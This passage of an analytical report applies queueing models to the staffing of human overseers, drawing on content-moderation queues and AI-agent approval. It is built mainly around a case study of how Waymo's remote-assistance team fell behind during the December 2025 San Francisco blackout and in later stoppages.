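They also compared two ways to share reviewers among three groups of queues. Under a strict ranking, reviewers take a job from a lower group only when the higher groups are empty. The strict ranking did the most good when reviewers were scarce. With more reviewers, reserving 40% of the choices for the middle group and letting the other two share the rest worked better, because the lowest group also contained valuable jobs that the strict ranking left until last.

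### Referring posts when reviewers are busy

A fixed threshold for referring posts to reviewers doesn't change with the length of the queue, so it sends them too many posts in a busy hour and leaves software to decide on posts they had time for in a quiet one. Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that refers a post if the expected benefit of a review outweighs the congestion it adds. Wang and Rachev's moving threshold for AI agents follows the same logic, but the moderation rule also accounts for how uncertain the software is.

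Let r be the expected loss per hour if the software has to decide alone and picks the better of its two options, keeping or removing the post. If people will view the post for ℓ hours, a review can save up to rℓ. The rule refers the post if

w · r · ℓ > Q

where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and w sets how much weight the loss gets relative to the queue.

Suppose half the posts of one type do 1 unit of harm an hour and the other half do 1 unit of good. Keeping them all or removing them all loses an average of 0.5 units per post per hour, so r is 0.5. In a second type, 10% of posts do 30 units of harm an hour and the rest do 5 units of good. Keeping them all loses an average of 3 units per post per hour and removing them all loses 4.5, so r is 3. A rule based on average harm would refer the first type before the second, because the first type's harm and good balance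 exactly, but reviewing the second type prevents six times as much loss. If people view the posts for ten hours and w is 1, the software refers the first type when fewer than 5 posts are waiting and the second type when fewer than 30 are waiting.

The longer posts stay in view, the greater the rule's advantage over policies that rely entirely on software or entirely on people. If that time quadruples, the average loss relative to a benchmark with the same reviewing capacity can quadruple under those policies, but the guaranteed limit on the rule's loss only doubles.

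Software that learns from reviewers also gets no correction on posts it never sends them. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a priority queue for posts whose review would teach the software most, and limit it to one post at a time so that it doesn't use up the reviewers' capacity. Software that approves agents' actions would need something similar, or it could keep approving a harmful kind of action indefinitely.

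All this assumes that a reviewer always finds the right answer. But even the trained annotators in the Twitter study agreed only moderately on what counted as hate.

### Surges, contractors and strain

After the attack on two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019, Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies of the attacker's video in 24 hours, more than 1.2 million of them at upload. At 30 seconds each, reviewing the remaining 300,000 by hand would have taken 2,500 hours. Platforms avoid much of this work by matching copies automatically. X's *TERREG Report 2025* describes labeling the digital fingerprints of prohibited content so that software can stop people from sharing it again. One decision then covers every copy the software recognizes, although a news report that uses the same footage may need a separate decision.

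Platforms also buy reviewing capacity from contractors, but those contractors may not have spare reviewers during a surge. Covalen, Meta's main moderation contractor in Dublin, announced 720 layoffs in spring 2026, according to infoLibre's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*. People who lose such jobs usually can't work for another of the same platform's contractors for six months, so the reviewers who could help soonest are unavailable during that time.

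The work can also harm moderators. According to HuffPost Greece's *Meta*, former contract moderators in Kenya have taken legal action over their work for Meta, describing post-traumatic stress and pay as low as $1.50 an hour.

Strict productivity quotas would add to the strain, and high utilization leaves little time for recovery. In the QUEST example, reviewers have 59 spare hours out of 1,660, which an extra 17 minutes away from the screen per eight-hour shift would use up. Facebook's planners estimate productive time partly from mouse and keyboard activity, so a reviewer who stops for a minute after a violent video may count as inactive. That is reasonable for measuring capacity, but using it to judge individuals would penalize reviewers for taking breaks they need.

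### Replacing reviewers with AI

TikTok's EU moderation staff fell 41% in about two years, from 6,354 to 3,738, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). The latest figure includes an increase of 64 over the second half of 2025. In July 2026, TikTok announced further cuts in Ireland, of 667 jobs according to infoLibre or about 300 according to Capital's *TikTok a anunțat concedieri masive în echipele de moderare*. Moise (2026), in *Moderarea postărilor pe TikTok se schimbă radical*, reports that TikTok also promised hundreds of new specialist jobs in Dublin. Because TikTok assigns posts by language, not region, cuts in one country can lengthen queues elsewhere.

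In March 2026, Meta said it would introduce more advanced AI once the AI consistently outperformed the company's current methods, and would then rely less on outside vendors (quoted in Social Media Today). Language models have already replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, according to a Financial Times report cited in Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. For some types of content, Meta aims to replace 90% by the end of the year.

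Whether the remaining reviewers can keep up depends on whether the work or the staff falls faster. Meta employees told The Guardian that some moderation groups had lost half or two-thirds of their people, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). If a team loses two-thirds of its people but only half its requests, its utilization rises by half, for example from 60% to 90%. Utilization rises further if AI has taken the easy cases and left the slow ones to the reviewers.

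The same employees said that the AI struggles with nuance, especially outside English. Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and catch 10% more violations. Both claims could be true, because an AI that made 25% fewer mistakes on 85% of posts and 55% more on the other 15% would still make 13% fewer overall, assuming people are equally accurate on both groups. An operator that replaces overseers because software does better on average could likewise overlook a kind of agent for which the software does worse.

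### Posts compared with agents' requests

Moderation is a good guide to the problems of volume and surges. A widely shared video can flood a moderation queue much as a failed login service can flood a queue of agents' requests. In both cases, people without the right skills can't help.

Waiting has different effects in content moderation and agent oversight. A post usually stays visible while it waits for review, and most of its harm may come early. If a post gets 80% of its views on the first day, a review after 24 hours can prevent at most 20% of them. The platform can drop the post from the queue once a review is no longer worth the time. An agent that has stopped for approval does no harm through the action while it waits, but each further day without an answer delays its work by another day.

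In content moderation, the author of a wrongly removed post can appeal, and other users can report a harmful post that a reviewer left up. But an agent has no reason to object when an overseer wrongly approves its action, so the operator has to look for these mistakes itself.

Moderation is therefore a closer model for agents that act first and have their work checked later. An operator could rank completed actions by how much damage undoing them could still prevent, as platforms rank posts by expected views. Reviewers would then see an unwanted email scheduled for tomorrow before one the agent sent yesterday.

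## A case: Waymo's remote assistance and the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, sent more requests for help than their human overseers could promptly answer. Some of the cars stopped and blocked the street while they waited.

### Seventy overseers for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, about 70 overseers were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They don't steer the cars. A car sends a question, an overseer suggests an answer, and the car decides whether to use it.

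The same month, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about this kind of work. His office published their replies in one file, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Waymo's reply lists one site in Arizona, one in Michigan and two in the Philippines. After answering a request, an overseer returns to a general pool and takes the next request from any car, as long as they are certified for that type of question. A specialist team in the United States handles requests involving collisions, police or towing.

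Waymo treats the number of requests as a trade secret, but the staffing figures set an upper limit on how much help the cars get. If all 70 overseers were always busy, each with one car, the average car would have an overseer's attention 2.3% of the time (70/3,000), or 84 seconds an hour. With more than 400,000 paid trips a week, that is at most 106 seconds per trip. The true figures must be lower, because overseers are sometimes free.

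Nobody outside the company can tell how often the overseers are free. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", but if requests are short, a team with almost no spare capacity could also answer that fast on an ordinary day. Suppose each request takes 20 seconds to handle and the load is 67 erlangs. With 70 overseers, Erlang C gives a mean wait of about 4 seconds, yet 5% more work would overload the team.

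The fleet has grown since. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* (2026) reports over 3,800 cars in September, but it still uses the February figure of 70 overseers on duty and mistakes it for the number employed. Keeping 70 on duty around the clock takes about 294 people working 40-hour weeks. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, gives a later count of more than 4,000 cars. If 70 overseers are still on duty, the average car can now get help at most 1.75% of the time. Waymo expects the number of overseers to grow more slowly than mileage, because its cars now ask fewer questions per mile.

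### Questions the cars answer themselves

In its letter to Markey, Waymo says the car settles the "vast majority" of requests itself before an overseer answers. In queueing terms, these requests abandon the queue, though some may do so after an overseer has started reading them. If answers always took 10 seconds and four in five requests disappeared by then, exponential patience would have a mean of about 6 seconds. Abandonment here mostly means that the car no longer needs help, whereas in other queues it is usually a sign of poor service. Slower overseers give the cars more time to solve their own problems, so a rising share of self-resolved requests could mean either better cars or longer waits.

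A pool that relies on cars withdrawing some of their requests is also vulnerable to anything that stops them from doing so. If cars normally withdraw four in five requests before an overseer spends time on them, but then start waiting for every answer, the same number of requests creates five times as much work for overseers.

### The evening of 20 December

The outage began with a fire at an electrical substation and affected nearly a third of the city. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's regulators of driverless taxis, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The filing gives this sequence of events:

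| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights are dark, and the cars cross without notable problems |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests rise well above normal, and answers take longer |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service and speeds up parking and recalling cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

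Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks an overseer to confirm that it can go, and it waits until someone replies. That evening, some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion.

The commission counts a stop if it lasts at least two minutes and the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 such stops in the area between noon and 11 p.m., or about two for every car that drove there. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, at most 63 stops. Wang reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that city officials gave a matching figure of more than 60 cars moved by hand.

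Waymo cautions that dark signals didn't cause all of these stops. Some cars were stuck in traffic or behind another vehicle, and it is not always clear that a car needed the help it got. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four successful crossings.

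The count also doesn't show how long the cars were stopped. The commission asked, but Waymo's answer gave no durations. If each stop lasted two minutes, the total would be 53 hours, but it could be much higher. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to GSMinfo. Hatlestad (2026) complains in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that Waymo also withholds the length of stops from the public version of its regular reports to the state.

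### Why a pool of this size fell behind

The blackout led many cars to send the same request for help at about the same time, much like batch arrivals in queueing theory. Each answer also didn't help a car for long, because the traffic lights at its next intersection were probably out too.

Even if every one of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 20-second answer, the total would have been only 39 hours of work, which 70 overseers with nothing else to do could finish in 33 minutes. But they also had the rest of the fleet to look after. With eight overseers free, the same work would take about five hours, and with three it would take 13. A backlog is therefore plausible if nearly all the overseers were already busy.

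It is also possible that only some overseers were certified for these questions, or that judging a chaotic intersection at night took much longer than 20 seconds. The outage knocked out cellular networks too, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have been unable to reach anyone. However, Waymo says a car that loses its connection can drive on to a suitable place and pull over, so the cars that stopped in intersections fit better with Waymo's account of a backlog.

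Smith suggests another cause in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, though he calls it speculation. He has seen companies in the industry manage requests badly when there are too many, and thinks poor sorting and assignment of requests could cause longer delays than the shortage of people alone would.

Smith also noticed that some of the stopped cars were blocking each other. If three cars are stuck behind a fourth, answering the three first doesn't get them moving, even if they asked earlier. An overloaded pool should start with the car that frees the most others, so it needs to know where the cars are relative to one another. A stopped car can also add to the queue by blocking other cars that then need help themselves. The machine-repair model includes only the opposite effect, in which a stopped agent relieves the queue because it sends no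 new requests.

Sharing one pool of overseers between cities probably helped San Francisco. The city had about 1,000 of Waymo's more than 2,500 cars at the time, so a separate team of proportional size would have had about 28 of 70 overseers. Cars in Phoenix or Los Angeles may have waited longer as a result, but Waymo hasn't reported on this.

The blackout is good evidence that a shared cause can overload a working pool of overseers. We can't tell how many overseers would have been enough, because Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or the number of people on duty that night. We also can't tell from a single blackout how often such overloads will occur.

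### Fewer questions or more overseers

Waymo's filing describes two changes the company has made. An internal alert now goes off when questions about dark signals spike, so staff can react sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of questions. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told a city hearing in March that cars informed of an outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights.

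A made-up example compares marking the region with hiring more overseers. Suppose 70 overseers normally handle 62 erlangs of 20-second requests, and a blackout adds 15 erlangs of confirmations.

| Situation | Load | Overseers | Requests that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 62 erlangs | 70 | 23% |
| Blackout, no change | 77 erlangs | 70 | Nearly all |
| Blackout, more overseers | 77 erlangs | 86 | 23% |
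| Blackout, nine in ten confirmations avoided | 63.5 erlangs | 70 | 32% |

If nothing changes, the queue at first grows by 21 requests a minute and keeps growing until so many cars are stopped that few are left to send requests. In the other three rows, the mean wait is about a second or less. Sixteen extra overseers would therefore work about as well as marking the region, but keeping them on duty at all times would take 67 more employees, who would have little to do on most days.

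The alert saves time but doesn't reduce the work. Suppose requests exceeded capacity by a constant amount from 5 p.m. onward. By 5:55, the backlog would be nearly four times as large as at 5:15, and the total waiting time would be 13 times as large. Requests continue after the service stops because cars returning to the depot still have to cross dark intersections. Parking them nearby and recalling them in waves, as Waymo did, avoids some of those crossings.

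An alert based on requests still comes later than necessary. Waymo detected dark signals at noon and lost power at its own facilities by about 3 p.m. If it could have marked the region then, the cars would have had the information two hours before the surge.

Marking a region also removes a human check from crossings that the car was unsure about, whereas adding staff would have kept it. Whether removing the check is safe depends on how often overseers used to refuse, and how often they were right to. Waymo describes the confirmations as a precaution from its early deployment, which suggests that refusals were rare, but it has published no figures. Overseers can also be wrong. Markey's investigation cites a federal finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from an overseer.

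Overseers would remain important in emergencies where the cars can't manage alone. If 1,000 cars each need a 20-second confirmation, 70 overseers with no other work can answer them all in under five minutes. The same team would need nearly two and a half hours if an earthquake blocked the streets and each car needed ten minutes of help.

### The critics and the company

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the blackout an "operational management failure" in an Associated Press story carried by Fortune. In his view, the cars' software did not appear to have failed, but the company couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once. He thinks Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble.

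Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, wants the government to require backup overseers for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman favor additional permits for fleets above a certain size, according to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal. Such permits make sense if larger fleets have more cars exposed to a common fault. But a headcount requirement alone would be a poor test, because an operator can need far more people for a flood than for a blackout affecting the same number of cars.

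City officials complained mainly about the burden on emergency services. At the March hearing, a deputy fire chief described a firefighter leaving other work to deal with a Waymo car at an emergency scene. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line, according to GSMinfo. It also reports that Waymo suspended service after Mayor Daniel Lurie demanded it. In its filing, Waymo attributes the suspension to street conditions and doesn't mention the mayor. If the call figures are right, the city's dispatchers had their own queue for Waymo's staff, separate from the cars' requests.

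Waymo argues that the outage itself caused most of the gridlock and that its cars handled the vast majority of dark signals. It told the commission that it knew of only two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car, and that the event raised no safety issue for the commission's current rulemaking. But at the hearing, a Waymo manager accepted full responsibility for "communication gaps" that evening.

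The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies in his inquiry refused to disclose how often overseers help their cars. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests reveals little about its technology, since the cars withdraw most of them. That is a fair point about how well the cars drive, but judging whether 70 overseers are enough requires knowing how many requests reach them and how long each one takes.

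Senator Markey had also asked how long requests wait, on average and at worst, before a person begins to handle them. Waymo reported a median transmission time of 150 milliseconds for its American sites and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. It said the average total response took seconds but gave no worst case. Markey's office then criticized the extra delay overseas, although a tenth of a second matters little when a car may have to wait minutes for a free overseer.

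### How other operators plan for busy overseers

The replies to Markey also describe what happens when help is unavailable, but most deal with a lost connection. In a blackout like San Francisco's, the connection may work while every overseer is busy.

| Operator | Stated fallback | Covers busy overseers? |
|---|---|---|
| Zoox (robotaxis) | Makes fewer taxis available, calls in more overseers or moves requests to another center | Yes |
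| Aurora (trucks) | Truck makes a safe maneuver, such as leaving the freeway, if nobody responds | Yes |
| Motional (robotaxis) | Car stops safely if the connection fails; field staff may help if nobody can resolve the problem remotely | Not stated |
| Nuro (driving software) | Car brings itself to a safe state if the connection fails completely | Not stated |
| Tesla (robotaxis) | Overseer may drive the car at up to 10 mph after trying everything else | No, it needs an overseer |
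| Waymo (robotaxis) | Car pulls over if it loses the connection; other sites take over if one fails | Not stated |

Zoox monitors how busy its overseers are in real time, so it can reduce demand before a queue forms. This works best if the load rises gradually, because cars already carrying passengers will keep sending requests. Interiano says that Aurora's trucks should be just as safe if an answer fails to arrive "for whatever reason." A truck on a freeway can usually reach a shoulder or an exit, but a taxi in a jammed intersection may have nowhere to pull over.

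Smith argues that industry standards should set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. Under the standard scale of driving automation, a level 4 system must reach a safe condition without human help. If a car pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs at level 3, where the system may rely on a person to take over.

### Waymo's later shutdowns

Waymo's cars got stuck several more times in 2026, for different reasons. In May, flash floods in Atlanta delayed what the company called "a handful" of cars, and Waymo suspended service there. One passenger's 20-minute trip took two and a half hours, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). She said support staff twice had to get the car to reverse out of water. This kind of help probably takes much longer than confirming that a car may cross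 an intersection.

On 4 July, traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, puts the number at around a dozen and blames crowds, traffic and road closures. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Lurie took the matter to the state. More overseers would have been little use to a car with an empty battery or no open road ahead, and marking a blackout on the cars' map wouldn't have helped either.

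These events all involved Waymo, so they don't show whether other operators' overseers would cope better.

Waymo paused its San Francisco service around 11 a.m. on 18 November, after heavy rain had flooded streets and some cars had become stuck. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes one in a flooded crosswalk. Five days later, with more storms forecast, Waymo shut down at 4 a.m., before they arrived, according to the L.A. Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Cars that stay in the depot don't block streets or send requests for help, but an operator can only keep them there if it knows about a disruption in advance, and there is no forecast for a substation fire.
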